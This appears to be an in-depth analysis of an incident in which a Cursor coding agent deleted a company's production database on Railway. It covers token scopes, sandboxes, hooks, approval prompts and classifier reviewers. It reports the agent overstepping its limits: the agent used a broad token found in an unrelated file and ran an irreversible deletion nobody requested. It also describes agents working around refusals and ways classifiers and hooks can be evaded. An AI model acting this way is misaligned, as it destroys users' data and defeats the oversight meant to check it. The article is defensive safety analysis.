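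In the Hacker News discussion that jeremyccrane opened about the incident, the commenter maxbond described prompting as an administrative control, a term from workplace safety. An administrative control is an instruction to be careful, while an engineering control is something like a guard on a saw. The programmer Hillel Wayne makes a similar distinction about the command lines programmers use on live servers. He suggests, among other things, connecting them to a copy of the database, so that even a command to delete everything loses no data.

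A permission boundary does not distinguish between requests by their purpose, however. Railway's server treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from a deployment script Crane had written. PocketOS's permission boundary worked as designed on 24 April, but it was set to the broadest possible scope.

### The dispute over the token

Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete a volume, but disagree about whether PocketOS could have had one with more limited permissions. In his post, Crane wrote that Railway did not restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", referring to the Unix user with unrestricted access. He added that customers had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions.

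Abdelwahab answered that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers, and that "the right scope existed". He conceded that Railway's process did not make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Railway's *Public API* documentation page lists three kinds of token that customers can create, as well as OAuth, a standard way for a user to give an outside app limited access to an account. In December 2026 the list still matched the one Abdelwahab gave four days after the deletion. A Railway workspace holds a team's projects, and a project can have several environments, such as staging and production.

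| Type | Where it works | Limit on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Only the user's own role |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None listed |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None listed |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin level |

Contrary to what Crane said, a customer could limit a token to one environment by using a project token. But he was right that tokens could not be limited by operation, so a customer could not create one that only managed domains.

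He also wrote that Railway's API had no role-based access control, which is doubtful. In the Railway support forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token, and a reply said that a token should inherit the access of the user who creates it. PocketOS could perhaps have created its token from a second account with a more restricted role, if that role was allowed to manage domains.

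Customers have asked for narrower tokens. In the same thread, another customer wanted a read-only token for "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a customer called brezzy1337 asked for tokens that would permit only listed operations.

According to Railway's current documentation, a customer who selects "No workspace" when creating a token gets an account token, which works in all of the customer's workspaces. Someone in a hurry could easily take "No workspace" to mean less access.

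### What a different token would have done

The request would have failed without a token, but removing one file might not have removed every credential from the machine. Railway's command-line tool saves a login session on the user's computer, and Railway's August 2026 guidance recommends that tool for coding agents working in a user's terminal. Keeping tokens off the disk protects a company only if the agent can't read another credential with the same authority.

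Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's remote MCP server instead. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to services. With this server, the user logs in through a browser and no token stays on disk. Railway announced the server on 17 April, a week before the deletion, according to its list of product updates. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using the server cannot "go rogue" because it has only a predefined set of tools. Whether that is true depends on what the tools do, and he does not list them.

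A project token for staging should have protected the production database, since Railway accepts such a token only for requests to the token's own environment. However, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an article from before the incident, shows code that finds a volume by its identifier and environment. This suggests that staging and production can each hold a copy of a volume under the same identifier. The agent's request named a volume but no environment. If PocketOS's volume existed in both, the outcome would have depended on how thoroughly Railway's server checked the token against everything the deletion would affect.

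The same arrangement might explain why the agent expected the deletion to affect only staging, though nobody has said how PocketOS set up its volumes.

PocketOS could not simply have replaced its domain token with a staging token, because the web addresses that rental firms use belong to production. A staging token would have suited the agent's task that Friday, but to limit the agent to that token, PocketOS would still have had to keep the domain token somewhere the agent could not reach.

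A project token for production was the narrowest of the three token types that could have covered the live domains, so it may be what Abdelwahab meant by "the right scope". It would probably not have prevented the deletion. A customer called 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* (September 2026) that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes but cannot rename them. The customer thinks renaming fails because the request names only the volume, so the server cannot tell whether the token covers the environment.

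0xsikipon lists deletion among the things that work, although by that logic the deletion at PocketOS might have failed too, because its request also named only the volume. The list is one customer's account from five months after the incident, and Railway has not confirmed it. If it is accurate and was also true in April, the token that PocketOS should have chosen would have protected its other projects but not its production volume.

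A token that could only add and remove domains would have prevented the deletion. The agent could still have removed a domain and cut rental firms off from the service, but PocketOS could have restored the domain without losing any bookings.

In August, Qovery (2026), another hosting company, introduced tokens that a customer can limit action by action. Its explanation closely fits the PocketOS case. When a company groups permissions into roles, a token that can change an environment can often delete it too. A person can judge when not to use the permission to delete, but an agent with the same token lacks that judgement.

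PocketOS could have built something similar on top of Railway. A small program on a machine the agent could not read would have held the token and accepted only two commands, to add a domain or to remove one. PocketOS would have had to write and maintain this extra code for a task that may come up a few times a month.

OAuth partly limited which operations an app could perform. Railway (2026) had launched it on 30 January, mainly for other companies' apps. A Railway employee told brezzy1337 that deleting a service through OAuth requires admin-level access, while personal tokens "bypass that check entirely". If the same check covered volumes, Railway would have refused a deletion from an app with member access. OAuth access tokens also expire after an hour, according to Railway's August guidance, so one left in a file would soon have stopped working. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token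 as long-lived.

Railway seems to have changed little about token scopes since then. The titles of its updates up to mid-July mention no narrower tokens. In August, Railway documented access groups, which control who in a team can see a project, and noted that they do not affect what a workspace token can reach. On 21 October, Railway cancelled every user session and token after an attack on its systems (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Customers had to create new tokens, but the documentation still offered the same types.

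OAuth may provide an exception. Railway's August guidance refers to "a few capability scopes" without naming them. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists the available permissions, none of which are for domains.

### What Cursor's sandbox could have blocked

Cursor's sandbox works earlier, on the programmer's computer, where it can keep a command from reading a file or contacting an address. On a Mac, the operating system enforces these limits on the command and every program it starts. The model's output can't loosen them, and Cursor protects its sensitive configuration files from sandboxed commands.

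Cursor's file limits would have done little to protect PocketOS. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent can by default read everything in the project folder and also files elsewhere on the computer. Cursor added an optional setting that makes the agent ask before reading anything outside the project on 1 October 2026, so PocketOS did not have it in April. The setting would not have covered the token's file if it was inside the project folder, and neither Crane nor Railway has said whether it was. Customers can hide particular files by listing them in `.cursorignore`, but they need to know which files contain secrets.

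The network limits are more relevant. By default, a sandboxed command can contact only approved addresses, most of which serve software packages and programming tools. Railway's API is not among them. What would happen to the agent's `curl` command today depends on the settings.

| Current setting | Effect on the request to Railway |
|---|---|
| Sandbox on, default address list | The sandbox blocks it, but the agent can propose running it again outside |
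| Sandbox on, Railway's API address added to the list | The request reaches Railway |
| Sandbox on, all network access allowed | The request reaches Railway |
| Sandbox off | The request reaches Railway |

Even the default is not a firm barrier. In Cursor's recommended mode, when the sandbox blocks a command, a second language model reviews the agent's attempt to run it outside the sandbox, and Cursor warns that this reviewer can make mistakes. That review would have been an improvement, since the request actually ran without one. But a reference monitor would have refused the request, whereas the sandbox leaves the decision to another model.

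Cursor already had sandboxing in April, and "Run in Sandbox" was a separate option in its settings until 22 May. The reviewing model became the recommended default on 29 May, five weeks after the deletion. Cursor's changelog does not show which addresses a sandboxed command could reach in April, or which setting PocketOS had selected. Since the request reached Railway, the command must have run either outside a sandbox or in one that allowed the connection.

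A network limit would also have been hard to use while letting the agent manage domains. Railway receives all its API requests at a single address, whether they rename a domain or delete a disk. If PocketOS had approved that address for domain management, the sandbox would also have let the deletion through. The sandbox's network limit only controls where a command connects, so Railway has to restrict what the command may do there.

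### Deletions that can be undone

Delayed deletion is a separate kind of protection. It still lets the agent delete the volume, but it keeps the data for a fixed period so somebody can reverse the mistake.

Railway had built this into its dashboard well before the incident. As Abdelwahab explains in his earlier article, the server first checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account uses two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor. It then schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels the deletion, the server restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data when the 48 hours end.

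The code in that article also suggests how the API came to lack the same protection. Its deletion function destroys a volume immediately unless the caller requests a delay and supplies certain details. The dashboard evidently requested the delay, and API calls did not. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it, so that a forgotten setting does no harm. By the same reasoning, the delay should be automatic, and immediate destruction should require a special request.

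Railway then extended the delay to its API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, gives the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Railway's documentation still presents the API as current and as the one behind its own dashboard, although Abdelwahab had called the route the agent took a "legacy endpoint".

If that delay had been in place a week earlier, PocketOS could probably have recovered its database the same day, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. The rental firms would still have been without bookings until he restored the volume, but they would not have spent Saturday working from three-month-old data.

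The 48-hour recovery window helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A failure in a live booking system is easy to notice, but a missing archive could go unnoticed for 48 hours over a weekend. The window also covers only what the hosting company includes. A customer, ebuka101, lost an entire environment, learned on Railway's forum that the deletion was final, and asked what the advertised 48-hour window was meant to cover.

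The deletion delay inconveniences customers who want to delete something. This is a smaller problem than losing a database, but it affects far more people. In the forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user could not set up a service again because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit. In August, alfer-svg complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that the API reported success while the volume stayed on the list.

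### The dispute over backups

Crane objected that Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so one deletion removed both, and that it had buried this fact in its documentation. The warning does appear near the bottom of Railway's *Backups*, in a list of caveats. Railway was blunter when it launched the feature, answering "It doesn't" in *Volume Backups* to a question about how backups help someone who has deleted the volume.

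Before the incident, another customer, augmentimpact, asked in the forum thread *Project backup* how to guard against a human error that wiped a project together with its volumes and their backups. A reply said that Railway let customers undo deletions for 48 hours, which gave them "kinda 'built in' backups", but did not mention that deletions through the API worked differently.

Crane had correctly described what Railway promised its customers, but Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and PocketOS got its data back from those. Customers cannot rely on a copy that only the hosting company's staff can restore. The customer in *Postgress volume lost* asked for any backup Railway might have and was told only that the deletion was permanent. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, so that customer's data may have been recoverable too. The public thread records no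 recovery, but Railway may have helped in a duplicate thread the customer had opened.

After the incident, a Railway employee told document8n in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that the company was separating backups from volumes. The Backups page still had the old warning on 4 December, so either the work was unfinished or nobody had updated the page.

Railway now offers several ways to protect Postgres databases. One, added in May, can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. But according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, only an exported copy kept offsite survives the deletion of the volume or project.

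To be an independent backup, that copy has to be stored where the credential that can delete the original can't reach it. The guide's worked example puts the exports in a storage bucket inside the same Railway project. The employee who answered document8n advised against relying on this, because whatever takes down the project may also take down the bucket. The token at PocketOS could act on everything in the account.

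Document8n responded that renting and monitoring a second provider to back up the first "seems excessive". In 2024, however, Google's cloud service deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The newsletter republished the article in 2026, after Google blocked Railway's account on 20 May and took the company offline.

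### Who should have set the limits

Many programmers blamed PocketOS. In the discussion that jeremyccrane opened, the commenter dpark wrote that a company cannot leave production secrets where an agent can read them, and that Crane's post contained no self-criticism. 9dev said that whoever issues a token has to find out what it can do, and cited the 3-2-1 rule for backups, which calls for three copies on two kinds of storage, with one offsite. simonjgreen asked why PocketOS had not tested its backups.

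Crane answered that Railway had given no warning when he created the token. If PocketOS had known what it could do, he wrote, "we would never have stored it".

This answer is fair about Railway's form, and Abdelwahab largely accepted it. Saltzer and Schroeder listed ease of use among their principles because people apply protections correctly only when doing so is routine. A menu in which "No workspace" means all workspaces does not meet that principle. A better choice from the menu might not have helped either, if a production token could still delete the volume.

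But not knowing what a token can do is a reason to keep it somewhere safe. Railway's documentation now says that an account token can perform any action its owner can, and tells customers not to share it. Even if that warning was missing in April, PocketOS could not work without its database, so it had good reason to ask Railway what the token could do. With little extra effort, it could have kept the token in a password manager and taken it out when a domain needed changing.

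The critics have the stronger case on backups. Railway warned in its documentation that deleting a volume would also delete its backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. A nightly export to another provider would have limited the loss to at most a day of bookings, whatever the cause. Crane's complaint about where Railway stored the backups explains why he felt safe, but a company can't know whether it can restore its data until it has tried.

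Railway was better placed than its customers to guard against the API's missing delay. Each customer would have had to discover the problem separately and could protect only its own account. Railway could fix it for all of them at once, and did so within a week of the deletion. Its dashboard already delayed deletions, and it had known since at least 13 April that a customer had lost production data because the API lacked this delay.

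### The costs and gaps of narrow permissions

Narrow permissions interfere with legitimate work. The customer who found that project tokens cannot rename volumes was trying to follow the principle of least privilege, but renaming one required a workspace or account token. A company that needs the stronger token once a month may leave it in a file for convenience, and then it has the same problem as PocketOS.

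An agent can also treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. The credential mismatch in staging was probably a refusal of this sort, and Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 turn to broad permissions after narrower ones failed. So the company has to limit the credential the agent is supposed to use, and also limit or remove every other credential it can reach. The second part is harder because few companies keep a complete list of old tokens.

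keeda, a Hacker News commenter, argued that a system built to withstand an eager intern or a disgruntled employee would also limit the damage an agent can do. This is a sensible starting point, but keeda also noted that agents are probably better than either at getting past barriers. A token that human colleagues overlooked for months may therefore not be safe from an agent that can search every file in seconds.

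Permissions are also of limited use when the job requires dangerous ones. The developer whose website lost its tables in July had asked Claude Opus 5 to repair the structure of a live database. The agent could not have done the work without permission to change tables.

The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had found two volumes attached to one database, decided to delete the spare, and picked the wrong one. A token that could not delete volumes would have prevented the loss, but it would also have stopped the customer from deleting the spare, which required the same permission.

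## Whether a human approval step would have held

When a job requires a dangerous permission, a company can let the agent keep it but require a person to approve each use. One refusal would have saved PocketOS's database, whatever the token allowed. But it isn't clear that anyone had the chance to refuse, and a person given the chance might well have clicked "Run".

### What an approval step needs

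An approval step works only if software holds the action until an answer arrives and the agent cannot give that answer itself. A person must also see the request and understand it well enough to know when to refuse.

An instruction to "ask first" in a rule file doesn't enforce approval, because the model may act without it. The Cursor user on Hacker News whose agent force-pushed without approval had such an instruction. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April did so for a different reason, which was that a person chose the wrong volume.

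Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* lists approvals among the "hard boundaries" on an agent and describes rules as "suggestions, not guarantees". An approval step is a hard boundary only in that Cursor's software makes the agent pause for an answer. The answer comes from a person, who may be tired or may misread the command.

### Cursor's run modes in April

Cursor's *Terminal*, as it stood on 10 May, sixteen days after the deletion, describes three run modes. "Ask Every Time" requires a person to approve every command. "Run in Sandbox" runs commands automatically inside the sandbox where possible. "Run Everything" runs all commands without asking. Customers can also keep an allowlist of commands that skip the sandbox and run immediately.

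| Setting | What would have happened to the request to Railway | Would Cursor have asked a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Every Time | It waits | Yes |
| Run in Sandbox, default network limits | It fails, and Cursor offers to skip it, run it outside the sandbox, or add it to the allowlist | Yes, after the failure |
| Run in Sandbox, all network access allowed | It reaches Railway | No |
| Run in Sandbox, with `curl` on the allowlist | It reaches Railway | No |
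| Run Everything | It reaches Railway | No |

Crane has not said which of these applied. Cursor confirmed, in reply to a complaint in the forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, that "Run in Sandbox" was the default and that commands in the sandbox run without asking for approval. If the default network limits were the same in April as in May, the request could have reached Railway without human approval only if PocketOS had loosened its settings or Cursor had malfunctioned.

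Crane doesn't mention a missing approval prompt, which counts slightly against a malfunction. He spends much of his post on Cursor's failures, and a missing prompt would have been a stronger complaint than a broken rule. A looser setting seems the most likely explanation, though it may not have been a deliberate choice to give up protection. After a sandboxed command fails, one of the three buttons is "Add to allowlist", which also approves the command for future use. A programmer who had clicked it weeks earlier for a harmless `curl` command might have allowed the deletion command too, if the entry covered `curl` in general.

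Cursor's documentation was also inconsistent about when commands need approval. Cursor's *Agent Security*, from the same month as the page on terminal commands, states that terminal commands need approval by default and does not mention the sandbox. A customer who had read only that page could reasonably have believed that Cursor would not run any command without approval. Cursor also warned on that page against ever using "Run Everything", but kept it as one of the three choices in the settings.

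Cursor was meanwhile steering people away from "Ask Every Time", the mode that always asked for approval. In April, a reply in the forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all* advised a user on that mode to switch to the sandbox so that the agent would stop asking about "every small thing". Cursor deprecated the mode four weeks after the PocketOS deletion. Customers can still get the same behaviour if they know to choose the "Allowlist" mode and leave the list empty.

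The "File-Deletion Protection" in the April settings would not have applied to the agent's `curl` command, which deleted no file on the programmer's computer. The protection prevents the agent from deleting files automatically, including with `rm`, the standard deletion command.

### Auto-review, which asks a model first

Auto-review has been the recommended default since 29 May. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes three checks in order. A command on the allowlist runs immediately. Other commands run in the sandbox if they can. The rest go to a classifier, a language model that reads the command, the user's current request and any custom instructions, and then decides whether to allow the command.

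When the classifier blocks an action, it sends an explanation back to the agent, which can drop the action or try something else. Cursor asks a person for approval only if the classifier has blocked an action and the agent still pursues it.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. To test it, they labelled 6,122 actions from Cursor's own developers and added invented cases, some involving production data. They don't publish how many dangerous actions it missed. In its announcement, Cursor calls the mode "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and it used nearly the same words in a heading in its July documentation.

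A classifier like this would have had a fair chance of catching the PocketOS request, because the command was explicitly a deletion and by all accounts nobody had asked for one. Cursor's classifier can also search the project's files, so it might have found the volume's identifier labeled "production" if PocketOS had recorded that anywhere in them.

Other companies' figures give a rough idea of the odds. Anthropic tested its classifier for Claude Code on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its task, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. At PocketOS, the user had apparently said nothing that could be mistaken for consent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a similar reviewer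 in OpenAI's Codex refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour.

Neither figure applies directly to Cursor, whose classifier runs on small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a fallback. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

A customer can add instructions for the classifier in plain English, such as "Every command that deletes something at Railway should go through approval first." A model may misapply these instructions too, and Cursor promises only that the classifier will "lean toward" blocking. But the classifier isn't trying to fix a login problem. Trębacz and colleagues give this as the reason for using a separate reviewer, since the agent doing the work is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

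### The "Destructive Guardrails" claim

Crane accuses Cursor of advertising a protection that failed. He quotes its documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" for live systems, which "can stop shell executions or tool calls". He gives no link, and the phrase does not appear in Cursor's May pages on terminal commands and agent security. Its origin has not been traced.

The closest match is Cursor's hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points in an agent's work. Two of the points listed in Cursor's *Hooks*, `beforeShellExecution` and `preToolUse`, resemble the "shell executions or tool calls" in Crane's quotation. A hook can allow an action, refuse it or make Cursor ask the user. One of Cursor's examples checks for changes to a live system and responds with the message "kubectl apply to prod requires manual approval" (`kubectl` is a program for controlling servers).

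The quotation might instead describe a product from another company. *Hooks for security and platform teams*, by Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak, lists security firms that supply ready-made hooks, including Snyk, whose Evo Agent Guard looks for dangerous tool calls as the agent makes them.

If the claim was about hooks, the protection was not on by default, because a customer has to create a configuration file and write or install the program it names. Crane never mentions doing either, and he would presumably have listed a failed hook among Cursor's failures. So there was probably no guardrail in place on 24 April. In that case his complaint is about marketing, because "can stop" is true even of a feature that customers must first set up.

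Hooks could have helped. The following configuration makes Cursor run a small program before any command that contains the word "railway", which appears in the address the agent used:

```
{
  "version": 1,
  "hooks": {
    "beforeShellExecution": [
      {
        "command": ".cursor/hooks/ask-first.sh",
        "matcher": "railway",
        "failClosed": true
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The program `ask-first.sh` would only need to return "ask", and Cursor would then show the command to a person. Without the `failClosed` line, Cursor lets the action proceed if the hook crashes or takes too long.

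A hook can be just as narrow as a written rule. Another of Cursor's examples blocks `git` commands, requires approval for those that use GitHub's own tool, and allows everything else. The deletion used neither, so this hook would have allowed it, just as the git rule, read literally, did not cover it. The "railway" hook can miss a request if an agent writes it into a file and then runs the file, because the command would contain only the file's name. Gomes and McPeak let their classifier open files for this reason.

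### What the reviewer would have seen

Cursor's approval prompt shows the full command, which the user can accept, refuse or edit. If Cursor did ask, or had been set to ask, the user would have seen the `curl` line with Railway's address, a long token, the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`.

A reviewer who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have made the same guess as the agent, because nothing in the approval request would have indicated production. The reviewer also couldn't have told what the token was for without remembering its characters.

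A reviewer could still have refused without knowing that production was at risk. Anyone who read as far as `volumeDelete` would have seen that the command deleted a volume, and nobody had asked for a deletion. A programmer who wondered why a login problem called for deleting a disk would probably have refused, but one who often wipes staging storage, or who saw only another long `curl` command, would probably have approved it.

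A better prompt would put the consequence first. The details of the volume below are invented, but the layout shows what a reviewer would need:

```
DELETE A DATABASE DISK AT RAILWAY?

Disk:            bookings-db
Environment:     PRODUCTION
In use:          yes, last written 4 seconds ago
Backups:         Railway will delete these too
Can you undo it: no
Token:           found by the agent in a file unrelated to this task
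Your request:    "Fix the login error in staging"
                 (no mention of deleting anything)
```

In April, neither Cursor nor Railway could have written this approval message alone. Cursor had the user's request and could have traced the token to a file the agent had opened. Railway knew which service was using the volume and in which environment. A hook could query Railway about the volume before Cursor shows the prompt, then supply a message that combines both companies' information.

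The agent should not write the description. It had misidentified the volume as belonging to staging, so its description would have read something like "Delete the staging volume to fix the credential mismatch", and the reviewer would have approved the mistake. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes an agent's messages from its classifier's input so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision.

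### How people answer repeated prompts

Even a clear prompt helps little if the user has stopped reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had reported 93% five months earlier.

High approval rates don't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the actions that reach it. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see which reviewers refuse it.

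Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People usually call this decline approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Either they were not reading from the start, or they did not recognise the danger when they read it.

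There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to PocketOS. The testers were working in somebody else's codebase, in an environment built for the study, and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was also making its classifier the default at the time, so the result suited the company. But Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands for the test, while the PocketOS command did not show the most alarming fact about the volume. It would be optimistic to assume that a programmer at PocketOS would almost certainly have refused it.

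Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among those with the classifier, 2.4% did. This comparison is weaker because people choose their own settings, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

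Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production. In March it said its classifier was no replacement for "careful human review" of such changes. This advice is consistent with the experiment only if the reviewer is careful, and most of the testers weren't.

Studies of browser warnings found similar habits long before coding agents. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found a sharp drop in visual processing the second time a warning appeared. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), examined more than 25 million warnings in real use. People continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a website's encryption, but about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers' users may differ, but the gap suggests that a warning's design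 affects how often people ignore it.

Claude Code's figures are consistent with this. Users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Many of the plan rejections are probably about design rather than safety. Still, people evidently read the plans, which appear less often than permission requests and are written in ordinary language.

People also respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the software not to ask again about terminal commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and people granted the agent more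 autonomy as they gained experience, so beginners are not the main cause.

Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send web requests. One employee had permanently approved a command that starts a second agent with no restrictions.

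Sandboxes also produce approval prompts. One user replied to Cursor's announcement of Auto-review that the sandbox "never properly works" and asked for a version without it. If PocketOS was using the default mode, the prompt about the deletion would have appeared after a network failure in the sandbox, when the natural reaction is to click "Run" and continue.

### Confirmation at Railway's end

Crane wants the hosting company to do the check. He argues that a destructive operation should require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. This has a practical advantage over prompts in Cursor because it would come up less often. A programmer may see dozens of terminal commands in a day, but few companies delete a production disk more than a few times a year.

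His suggestions are not equally good, and a typed confirmation is one of the weaker ones. An API lets programs act without a person present, so if Railway's server requires a typed confirmation, the program that sent the request supplies it. An agent can read the error message, look up the volume's name with the token it already holds, and resend the request with the name filled in.

Requiring the agent to type the volume's name might still have stopped this deletion. By its own account, the agent never checked which environments the volume served. Looking up the name would have added it to the agent's context, and if it had included "production", the agent might have abandoned the plan. That would have been a useful check on a mistaken belief, but not human approval, and it would not have helped if the volume had a name like "postgres-data".

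Approval through a separate channel is different, because the answer does not come back through the API. It could work like this:

1. The agent sends the deletion request, and Railway's server checks the token as it does now.
2. The server deletes nothing. It replies that the request is waiting for approval.
3. The server sends the account's owner a message that names the volume, its environment and the token.
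4. The owner accepts or refuses with something the agent cannot operate, such as a passkey, a login credential on a phone that needs a fingerprint or PIN.
5. If nobody answers within a day, the request expires.

This answers the objection that an API has no person to ask, because the account belongs to a person even when a program makes the call. Railway already emails administrators when somebody schedules a deletion in its dashboard.

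A human approval step would very probably have held on 24 April. Crane says he created the token himself, so he would presumably have received the approval request, and he was on X complaining to Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. He would not have needed much technical judgement to reject a request to delete his production database on an afternoon when nobody at PocketOS had planned to delete it. A request that showed only an ID, such as "Approve deletion of 3d2c42fb-...?", would have been far less safe, since he might have assumed that it was part of the work in staging.

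The approval request has to go through a channel the agent can't access. Email may not qualify, because some people give agents access to their inboxes, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw. An agent that controls a browser could also open the message and click the link. Text messages can appear on the owner's computer too, if the phone copies them there. A passkey is safer because reading the message is not enough to approve the request.

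Repeated approval requests can also wear people down in a separate channel. In Uber's account of a September 2022 breach, an attacker with a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. An agent that keeps retrying a refused deletion could have the same effect without any bad intent. Railway could prevent this by sending one message per volume and rejecting further requests after a refusal.

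Automated work is harder to accommodate. Some companies run scripts that create a test database every night and delete it before morning, and those scripts would stall until someone approved the deletion. Railway could let owners mark an environment as disposable and skip the approval there. But changing that mark would need approval too, or an agent could mark production as disposable and then delete it. A company would also have to keep production data out of disposable environments, which requires the same distinction that the PocketOS agent got wrong.

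The same system might have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, although no agent was to blame there. That customer meant to delete a spare disk and would have expected the message. If it had shown only an identifier, the customer would presumably have approved the deletion. A message showing that a running database had written to the disk seconds earlier would have given the customer a reason to stop.
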